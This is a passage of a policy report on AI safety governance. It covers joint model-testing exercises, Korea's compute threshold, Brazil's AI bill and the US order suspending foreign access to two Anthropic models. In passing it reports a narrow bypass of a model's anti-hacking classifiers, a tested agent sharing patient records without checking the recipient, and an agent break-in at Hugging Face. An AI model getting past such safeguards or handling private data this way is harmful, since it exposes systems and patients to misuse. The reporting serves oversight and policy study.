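Of the 158 tasks listed by source (each agent received 156), 148 came from seven public benchmarks written in English, one of which France contributed. Kenya wrote the other ten, on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was the only country to write new tasks for the exercise.

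The origins of the older tasks are easy to see, since they involve GitHub, Twitter and, in one case, an application for an American Social Security number. Some of Kenya's tasks involve Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and its payment service M-Pesa. In the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced these names with Airtel and Airtel Money, and changed some references to international bank account numbers to UPI, India's instant payment system. This kept the method of attack but moved it to a service that an Indian customer might use.

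Ten tasks can show that an agent will help with a mobile-money scam, but they are too few to measure how often. If an agent passed five of them, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way. The tasks also test only what the agent does. A full threat model of the scam would have to cover whether a customer would believe the message and whether the phone company would block the transfer.

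Kenya's staff also translated tasks into Swahili, graded the results, wrote the Swahili analysis and helped to examine the cybersecurity records. They noticed, for example, that Agent A had shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and supplied the grading guide. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

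Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration", meaning one party provides labour or data while others control the computers and the rules. The label may be too harsh. They acknowledge that the public documents they relied on can't show whether Kenya chose its role. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running models.

Kenya could also repeat some of the work without needing permission. Vij and colleagues published the February 2025 prompts in Moonshot's public repository, and anyone can download the two models. Kenya would mainly need computers and people to run them. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya now has a safety institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own. Segun and colleagues found no such institute there in 2025.

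For future exercises, Adan and colleagues propose that every member lead at least one category of harm, including how to score it, and get direct access to the models. Kenya could then write the prompts for a test on mobile-money scams and also decide what counts as a failure. This would cost more, and results would be harder to compare if members scored similar harms differently. The Network could limit that problem by keeping a common core of tasks and letting each member add its own.

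### The cybersecurity tests

Britain's institute led the other half of the third exercise, working with Australia and the European Union's AI Office. They gave two more open-weight models hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, one with 40 tasks and the other with 79. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's settings affect the results.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Removing one of the agent's tools or changing its instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process and produce on each task added almost no successes. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's results but not the other's. The full report contradicts itself about which model this was, and the shorter account in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives only one of the two versions.

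On one benchmark, keyword searches also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around the faults, but they may have made these two look less dangerous than they were. An institute that relied on such scores could therefore approve an unsafe model.

### The Network's 2026 guidance

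In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), which addresses several of these weaknesses. It recommends running each item several times, reporting the margin of error, and checking judge models' ratings against human ratings on a representative sample.

The guidance suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct a judge's results. Suppose a judge passes 50% of 1,000 answers. People then grade 100 of those answers and pass 40, while the judge had passed 52 of the same 100. The judge is too lenient by 12 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 38%. The sample has to resemble the rest of the test. The figures from Japan suggest that evaluators should make a separate correction for each kind of task. They would also need one for each language, which the guidance doesn't specifically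 require.

Even checking a judge takes many human grades. If its grades differ from human grades on 30 of 100 answers, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. To estimate that rate to within five percentage points, an institute would need more than 300 human-graded answers in every language.

Another recommendation is that evaluators who adjust their instructions to get the best from a model should do so on one set of tasks and report results from another, which is difficult when there are few tasks. NAAIMES suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test, though it calls this a rule of thumb and notes that the number of items matters more. Out of 156 tasks, that leaves between 31 and 47, with a margin of error of 14 to 18 points. A country with few tasks in its own language may do better to leave the instructions unchanged and use every task for the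 result.

NAAIMES also advises keeping questions or answers private where possible, because a model may have seen public ones during training. The joint tests relied heavily on public benchmarks. For that reason, new tasks in Swahili or Telugu would be more informative, as long as they stayed private.

The guidance covers only the use of existing benchmarks to test models automatically. It leaves out red teaming, tests of agents and advice on writing new tests, so it offers little help with Singapore's challenge or Kenya's ten fraud tasks. AISI expects the Network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents. Meanwhile, Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete AI systems, including how to identify relevant risks and build realistic test environments.

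## South Korea and Brazil: AI laws with borrowed thresholds and categories

The institutes in the joint tests could examine any model they could download, but a law has to specify in advance which systems it covers, and legislators often start from rules that exist elsewhere. South Korea took a threshold from the United States that is based on the assumption that a model's danger depends on how much computation goes into training it. Brazil's Congress is still debating a bill whose risk categories closely resemble the European Union's, where danger is assumed to depend on what people use a system for.

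### What South Korea's act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a presidential decree that supplies the details. In *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Jie (2026) reports that officials presented the act as the first national law with safety duties for frontier AI. The EU had begun applying similar duties in August 2025.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law places duties on a model's developer. South Korea's is 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). A company with 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost about $140 million. Some accounts, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, give the threshold in operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's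 speed, but the decree sets it as a total number of operations.

The decree has two further criteria, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The model must use cutting-edge AI technology, and it must be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. A model has to meet all three criteria, so the extra two can exempt a very large model but can't bring in a smaller one. The law firm Baker Botts said earlier drafts also covered systems "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. Shin & Kim does not mention this route in the final decree.

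The act also has duties that don't depend on computation.

| Kind of AI | What puts a system in this group | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance | The three criteria above | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system, and send the results to the science ministry |
| High-impact | Use in a listed field, with a possible significant effect on life, safety or rights | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records for five years |
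| Generative | Producing content such as images or video | Tell users in advance and label what the system produces |

A company doesn't need the ministry's approval to release a model. Fines go up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is trivial next to the cost of training. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations.

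CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the act, lists health care, drinking water, transport, hiring and loans among the high-impact fields. If the Nairobi lender that turned down a market trader operated in Seoul, its system would probably fall within these fields, as would an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses in clinics. These are deployment risks, and South Korea regulates them however small the model is. The borrowed threshold applies only to the first row of the table.

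### What the number assumes

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the figure of 10²⁶ to an executive order by President Biden. The stated reason for the figure was the danger that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. South Korea's government cited the American figure when it chose its own, although President Trump had by then revoked the order. The Korean decree therefore combines a criterion about fundamental rights with a number that American officials chose because of weapons and hacking.

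The case for counting computation comes from research on scaling. Researchers at Baidu, and later at OpenAI, found that models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data, both of which take more computation. If a generally better model is also better at finding security holes, then computation is a rough indicator of danger. Developers can also work out the total before training starts, when there is no model to test.

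Computation is only a proxy for capability, which is just one part of a threat model. A law that relied on computation alone would also rest on the assumption that a given amount of it always produces about the same capability.

### Claude models below the threshold

That assumption has become hard to defend. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably fewer operations. The count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall outside South Korea's duties for high-performance AI, regardless of their capabilities.

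Reinforcement learning helps to explain why. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures for three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. South Korea counts the computation in later stages, but a relatively small amount of it may add a lot of capability.

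According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute alone can miss capable models. He added that this threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have brought that incident under South Korea's act, however, because the act applies to companies that provide AI to others, and OpenAI was still evaluating the agents.

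Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ poses a "systemic risk". It also lets the European Commission designate models trained with less computation on other grounds, a power that South Korea appears to lack.

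South Korea's threshold may still cover the most capable models. After Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026) started a forum thread in *backslashN's Shortform*, where the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the word "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that they did. If so, the threshold separates the top tier from the rest, roughly as its designers intended.

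A fixed compute threshold may not cover models as capable as Fable 5 for long. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that new methods have since cut the requirement to a third, so a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. Another similar improvement would cut that to about 3 × 10²⁵, and two more after that would take it below even Anthropic's proposed threshold. A government that wants to keep covering such models would have to keep lowering its threshold. South Korea can do this fairly easily because the number is in the decree, so parliament doesn't have to amend the act.

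### Which models qualify, and who could check

The criteria don't list specific models, and labs usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. Some American models probably qualify, and Mythos and Fable are the most likely of Anthropic's. Korean models probably don't, because reaching 10²⁶ operations is so expensive, so for now the duties borrowed from the United States may apply only to foreign companies.

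Outsiders can make a fair estimate of an open-weight model's training compute. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's 2024 pilot, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below South Korea's. Anyone can check the parameter count in the downloaded file, but the estimate also relies on Meta's figure for the number of tokens.

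Developers of closed models usually publish neither number, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶. If the new estimate is right, a Korean official who relied on the old one would have wrongly counted those models as above the threshold.

The act requires large foreign companies without an office in South Korea to appoint a local representative, whom the ministry can ask for information. A company must do this if it exceeds any of several size limits, such as a million Korean users a day. The representative's tasks include submitting the results of the company's safety work. The act also provides for South Korea's AI safety institute, which can test how a model behaves and has compared an agent's behaviour in Korean and English for the International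 Network. The institute could check a claim that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but it would need the company's records to confirm how much computation was used to train the model. Whether a government can demand those records depends on its legal powers.

The training-compute threshold was meant to spare regulators from testing every model, but South Korea is probably better equipped to test a foreign model than to verify whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

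### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024, after receiving nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). The bill went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised. The Chamber hasn't finished its own version of the bill.

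In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate has to vote again if the Chamber changes the text. By July, the Chamber had postponed its vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

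The Senate's text sorts systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights. A press account by Vilela lists the risk levels as excessive, high, medium and low. Developers may not offer excessive-risk systems, and high-risk systems carry the heaviest duties. This is very close to the EU's AI Act, which also bans some uses, strictly regulates a list of high-risk uses and places few requirements on the rest. In threat-modelling terms, both laws start from the asset, here a person's life or rights, while the labs start from the attacker.

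Brazil's senators added to what they borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Vilela reports that their bill bans systems that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas the EU's act leaves out military systems. The bill also bans systems that predict crimes, while the EU bans crime prediction only when it assesses individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Senate also wanted AI companies to pay for the copyrighted works they use in training, which EU law doesn't require.

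Categories of use are harder to apply than compute thresholds to general-purpose models, because a model with no fixed use could end up in a medical device or a video game. People who misuse a model, like the five bank robbers, also wouldn't register their use as high-risk. The Senate therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers would assess a model's likely uses and whether it poses a systemic risk, a term that the EU also uses, and would document their tests if it does. The text sets no compute threshold, which avoids the problem that the Claude models exposed, but it leaves the first judgement of a model's risk to its developer, the company with the most to lose if that judgement is unfavourable.

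### Who would enforce it in Brazil

Brazil's government has proposed a companion bill to create a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). An opinion piece in that newspaper warns that the main bill, as written, could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promises. Until Congress passes both bills, no Brazilian agency has a mandate to check a foreign lab's assessment of systemic risk. The electoral court has made the most immediate demands in 2026, with rules for that year's campaign that Startupi describes as severe.

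Brazil is also not a member of the International Network, so an agency under SIA would start without the shared tests that South Korea's institute can use, at least to assess what a model can do.

A Brazilian agency would be in a much better position to check how people use AI inside Brazil. Suppose a police force buys software that ranks residents by their likelihood of committing a crime. The police have the contract, the rankings and the arrest records, and a Brazilian court could obtain them. The agency could compare the rankings with what happened later, or find out how often the software flagged people from one neighbourhood, without knowing how much computation went into it. It would need the foreign developer mainly for questions about how the software works and what went into its training.

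### Policing, dependence and small systems

Gupta and Reddie, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, think compute thresholds miss software of this kind. Their main example is Ukraine's armed forces, which use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. The researchers apply the same reasoning to surveillance tools that companies sell to governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. They argue that the immediate dangers for people there are excessive policing, exclusion by biometric systems and the suppression of dissent.

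As a rough calculation, suppose a face-recognition model needs 75 billion operations to learn from one image, and its developer shows it 200 million images. Training would take 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly seven million times less than South Korea's threshold. Any plausible compute threshold low enough to include this model would also include a large share of the world's ordinary software.

The objection is weaker against South Korea's act as a whole, because the high-impact list includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests. But the act may have a gap here. It places duties on those who provide AI and exempts those who only use it, so a police force that buys a finished system might count as a user, leaving the duties to the supplier.

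Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute thresholds hold back local innovation in poorer countries and force them to depend on foreign services. This argument is weaker, partly because they discuss thresholds for safety duties together with American limits on chip exports, which work very differently. A limit on chips can stop a Brazilian company from training a model, but a safety duty that starts at 10²⁶ operations costs that company nothing unless it has perhaps $140 million to spend on a single model. A low threshold, or one that later reached ordinary research models, could impose costs on local developers. The paper doesn't measure the costs in any country.

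ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint about burdens. It calls South Korea's threshold blunt, objects to the amount of reporting, and would prefer to regulate how AI performs. Gupta and Reddie likewise want governments to judge what systems can do, using regularly updated tests. Both proposals are attractive in principle, but replacing the threshold with tests would be hardest for the governments with the least money, because testing performance takes computers, specialists and access to the model, while counting operations takes a spreadsheet.

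### What a shared threshold saves

The best argument for borrowing thresholds is practical. A regulator with five employees can't investigate every model on the market, but it can use a threshold to identify the few companies it needs to contact. If several countries use the same number, a developer can classify each model once and send much the same documents to all of them. If a country writes its own definition, a foreign lab may ignore it or withhold the product. At the UN meeting in Geneva, companies and officials described problems that incompatible rules already cause.

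However, sharing documents saves more than sharing the threshold does. OpenAI wrote one governance framework for both California and the EU, although California's threshold is 10²⁶ and the EU's is 10²⁵. South Korea could probably lower its threshold to 10²⁵ and still accept a document OpenAI wrote for the EU. Without setting a threshold, Brazil could ask developers for the documents they already give to larger regulators.

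If California, South Korea and several other governments all use a threshold of 10²⁶, none of the duties tied to it would apply to a capable model just below it, and none of those regulators would receive a report that might warn the others. The EU's lower threshold would catch some of these models. A small regulator that wanted the benefits of a shared system could therefore adopt the common threshold and keep the power to add models below it by name, for example after an incident or a worrying test result from another country's institute.

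## The US order that cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A government order that names a domestic developer's model can affect users in every country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came back nineteen days later.

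### Who had access before the order

In April, Anthropic had introduced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public and gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair holes in critical systems. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic didn't name.

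The US government and Britain's AISI also had access, and AISI published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks. By early June, the European Union said Anthropic had offered it access after talks. Anthropic had also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Most other governments and central banks couldn't use the model, although their countries' banks probably ran much of the same software as the American banks that had access.

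Anthropic then widened the programme, opening Mythos to more than 150 organisations in early June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries were to get access. The US order came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the expansion.

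On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that appear to involve help with hacking.

### A licence for every foreign user

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's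 other models stayed available.

US export controls normally apply when a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner in the US. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of these laws to the use of a model. A customer in Nairobi who sends a question to a data centre receives an answer, not the model itself. Export specialists quoted in the Miami Herald said the regulations don't control this kind of remote access. They may be right, but Anthropic complied the same night, so the legal doubts didn't help anyone who needed the models.

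### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. An official gave some reasons in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Another company had claimed it could get around the safeguards, and the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

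These reasons amount to a threat model. The actor is a foreign intelligence service, the capability is Mythos's skill at hacking, the weakness is poorly protected American government systems, and the victim is the United States. Under this model, a short delay makes some sense because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. The weakest part is using nationality to identify the actor. The order treated Japan's finance ministry the same as a Russian spy agency, and a competent spy agency could probably find an American to open an account.

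Researchers at Amazon produced the report that alarmed the government. Anthropic answered that they had found only a narrow way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that no tester had found a way to unlock its hacking abilities in general. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If China already had a model that could do this work, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 would have denied the country very little.

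Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. But Fortune (2026) reported that many cybersecurity experts also said the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. More than 100 specialists signed an open letter against the order. Others thought Anthropic may have been reckless to release Fable 5 at all. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

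Anthropic also objected to the process. It said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that new releases would stop across the industry if regulators recalled every company's models over narrow bypasses. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures.

Some observers saw the order as punishment of Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If the quarrel influenced the order, a foreign government couldn't have predicted the shutdown from any test of the model. But the quarrel doesn't explain everything. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI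 to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A country that bought from both companies would still have depended on decisions in Washington.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which were listed in an annex to a new letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the permission extended to their foreign employees, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Foreign governments and companies still had no access.

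The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, on conditions that Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change.

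| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | General public worldwide |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | More than 100 approved US organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Access restored, with no separate date for foreign partners | General public worldwide |

Foreign governments could therefore use Fable 5 again from 1 July, like anyone else. The date for Mythos 5 is less certain. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The next day, it announced that access to both models was "now restored", without saying whether every foreign partner had it back.

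The difference matters to a bank that wants to find holes in its own software. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that could help either an attacker or a defender, including searches for security flaws. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model. A bank outside Glasswing got a very capable assistant back on 1 July but still lacked the defensive tool that Glasswing's members were using.

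### Which governments could test the models

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards. After the order, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong".

It is less clear whether AISI had access during the shutdown. The order covered every foreign national, so British testers would have needed a licence, and Anthropic mentioned no exemption for them. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos, but Anthropic did not name it among the testers of Fable 5.

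A finance ministry in another country therefore had very little evidence to judge the order by. It could read what American officials said about Amazon's findings, Anthropic's rebuttal, and eventually Anthropic's report of the American testers' verdict. AISI's published evaluation was more independent, but it covered Mythos Preview, which had none of the disputed safeguards in Fable 5. Nobody outside the United States appears to have published a test of the bypass, so a ministry couldn't have checked whether the danger justified the shutdown.

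Even Britain could not rely on being allowed to test models before their release. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses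 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

This affects countries beyond Britain because AISI coordinates the International Network, whose members with fewer staff and computers benefit from what it learns. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who argued that an institute "has no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models. He wants governments to make independent tests mandatory. That might work for Britain or the European Union, whose markets the labs want, but a company could decline to sell its newest model in a small country that required them.

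The United States has extended its own access to frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Anthropic promised in June to give American officials earlier and broader access to its most capable models. Other governments have much less access. India's safety institute is still seeking it, and Germany has decided to found an institute of its own.

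### A danger missing from the frameworks

The labs and AISI had been right to worry about cyberattacks. Many countries use the same operating systems and browsers, so a flaw that Mythos can find in one country exists in the others too. Chatham House recalls a malicious program that spread by accident through more than 200,000 computers in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. A bank in Nairobi and one in New York both needed to repair such flaws before criminals got similar tools. The position that frontier risks are the same everywhere is largely right about the hazard itself, but the New York bank had a better chance of getting Mythos to help with the repairs.

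The companies' safety frameworks that METR compared do not track sudden loss of access as a risk, and AISI's research agenda, as Ireri and colleagues summarise it, does not include the subject. These documents concern the harm a model could do once people can use it. Restricting a dangerous model is one of the remedies, but the restriction can itself harm a country that depends on the model.

The UN's scientific panel had warned that a supplier could coerce countries by withdrawing computing power. After the order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". In *Locked in*, the British think tank IPPR now considers it a realistic possibility that critical systems in Britain could lose service.

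A threat model for loss of access could start with a bank whose security team has begun to use Mythos 5. The actor is a foreign government that, for its own reasons, can cut off access by sending the supplier a letter. The bank's weakness is that it has no equally good substitute. Suppose the team can check 20 programs a day with the model and two without it. Over 18 days without access, it would check 36 programs instead of 360, while criminals who already had another capable model would be unaffected.

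The harm in June was probably smaller than this example suggests. Mythos 5 was three days old, so few organisations can have relied on it heavily. Anthropic's other models kept working, which should have included Mythos Preview for those who had it. Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies, but didn't name a foreign bank or ministry that was attacked as a result.

The harm could be much greater once essential services depend on a model. If the United States restricted the model behind the clinic assistant described earlier, the assistant could stop working in all 1,000 clinics at once, whereas the imagined storm affected only 300. Evaluations of the model wouldn't reveal this weakness. A health ministry could test for it by switching the assistant off for a day, with staff prepared, and recording which services stopped.

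Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now working on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. In their draft, severity depends on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might make abrupt orders less likely, because officials could consult it before restricting a model. But it measures only the danger of leaving the model available, and a foreign government would also want a count of the hospitals and banks that would lose access.

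### Access, domestic models or stronger institutions

The episode gave new urgency to advice that several policy institutes had written for "middle powers". The term loosely covers countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have money and influence but can't match the United States or China in AI. The institutes differ on whether these countries should try to secure access to American models, develop their own technology, or prepare their institutions for trouble.

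Aligning with the United States is the most direct route to access. A country might offer an American company energy, public data or preferential treatment in return for access to its best models. Chatham House wrote on 3 June that this would not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days later, the US order cut off the fifteen partner countries, which had only just received their access.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries could make a cut-off more expensive by hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buying shares in the labs, and using frontier AI so widely that companies would be reluctant to lose their custom. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had already urged middle powers to concentrate on adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. This could bring large economic benefits, but the June order showed that it doesn't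 guarantee access, because the government overruled Anthropic, which didn't want to lose its customers. A contract with Anthropic for guaranteed access wouldn't have helped, since the order also required licences for transfers within a foreign country. Complaints from paying customers may still have helped to end the controls within three weeks.

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues think the best policy depends on how quickly AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. They combine these two variables into four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the incentive and the ability to restrict its best models. They see the events of June as an early sign of this scenario. The other three are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

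Governments don't know which scenario they will face, so Winter-Levy and colleagues look for policies that work in most of them. They mainly recommend controlling something the AI industry can't easily replace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) names several candidates, including the European machines that print advanced chips and the memory that South Korea makes for those chips. But it warns against using them as "instruments of pressure", which could provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The two papers therefore disagree about how Washington would react. A country may not deter a cut-off unless it hints that it might withhold something, but hinting could make it lose access sooner. Kenya has no such product, so it can't try either approach.

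Domestic models would remove the dependence more completely, but they would be expensive. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, nearly all of Kenya's GDP. Jacob Helberg of the US State Department thinks countries shouldn't try to copy American technology at all. His essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) calls national copies of the whole AI industry the surest way to stay behind. It appeared on 23 June, when foreigners needed a licence to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

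Brookings takes a middle path, "modular sovereignty", in which countries would build some parts of the technology together and continue to buy the rest. Brookings sees the best opportunity in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where customers care who controls a system as well as what it costs. Governments would create the market through joint purchasing. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year, compared with up to €10 billion in public money for its planned AI computing centres.

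Most of this would take years, and even Japan's main project for industrial AI plans to use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, an American company. For the security team that lost Mythos 5, the most useful idea in the Brookings paper is the smaller one of keeping open-weight models as a fallback. Nobody can switch off a model that the bank has already downloaded, and an institute can test it without asking permission. The fallback would probably be weaker, so its value depends on the size of the gap that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe.

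Chatham House has more faith in institutions. It wants the International Network to share threat information and support emergency teams that can work across borders. It also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host private channels for governments and companies to use in a crisis. These measures would not have restored access to Mythos 5, but a country without the model could still have learned which flaws others had found and how to repair them. The Network would need new powers and staff for this, because its members have so far worked mainly on testing methods.

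*The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) likewise treats institutional capacity as a question alongside access to models such as Mythos. The bank with the old payments server shows why both matter. It didn't need a frontier model to discover that the server was eight months out of date. If Mythos found 500 more flaws and the bank's engineers could repair ten a week, the work would take almost a year. More engineers would help this bank sooner than better access would. A Japanese bank with hundreds of engineers, by contrast, could lose a great deal from 18 days without the model.

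## India's safety institute and its search for access

India has many of the software engineers that a small bank in Nairobi lacks, but in April 2026 the Indian government had no more access to Mythos than Kenya's did. It had spent the previous two years deciding what an Indian AI safety institute should do, and most of the projects it funded dealt with deepfakes, bias, privacy and ways to audit AI systems. Within weeks, Mythos had made cyberattacks a concern for the finance minister.

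### Whether to copy the British institute

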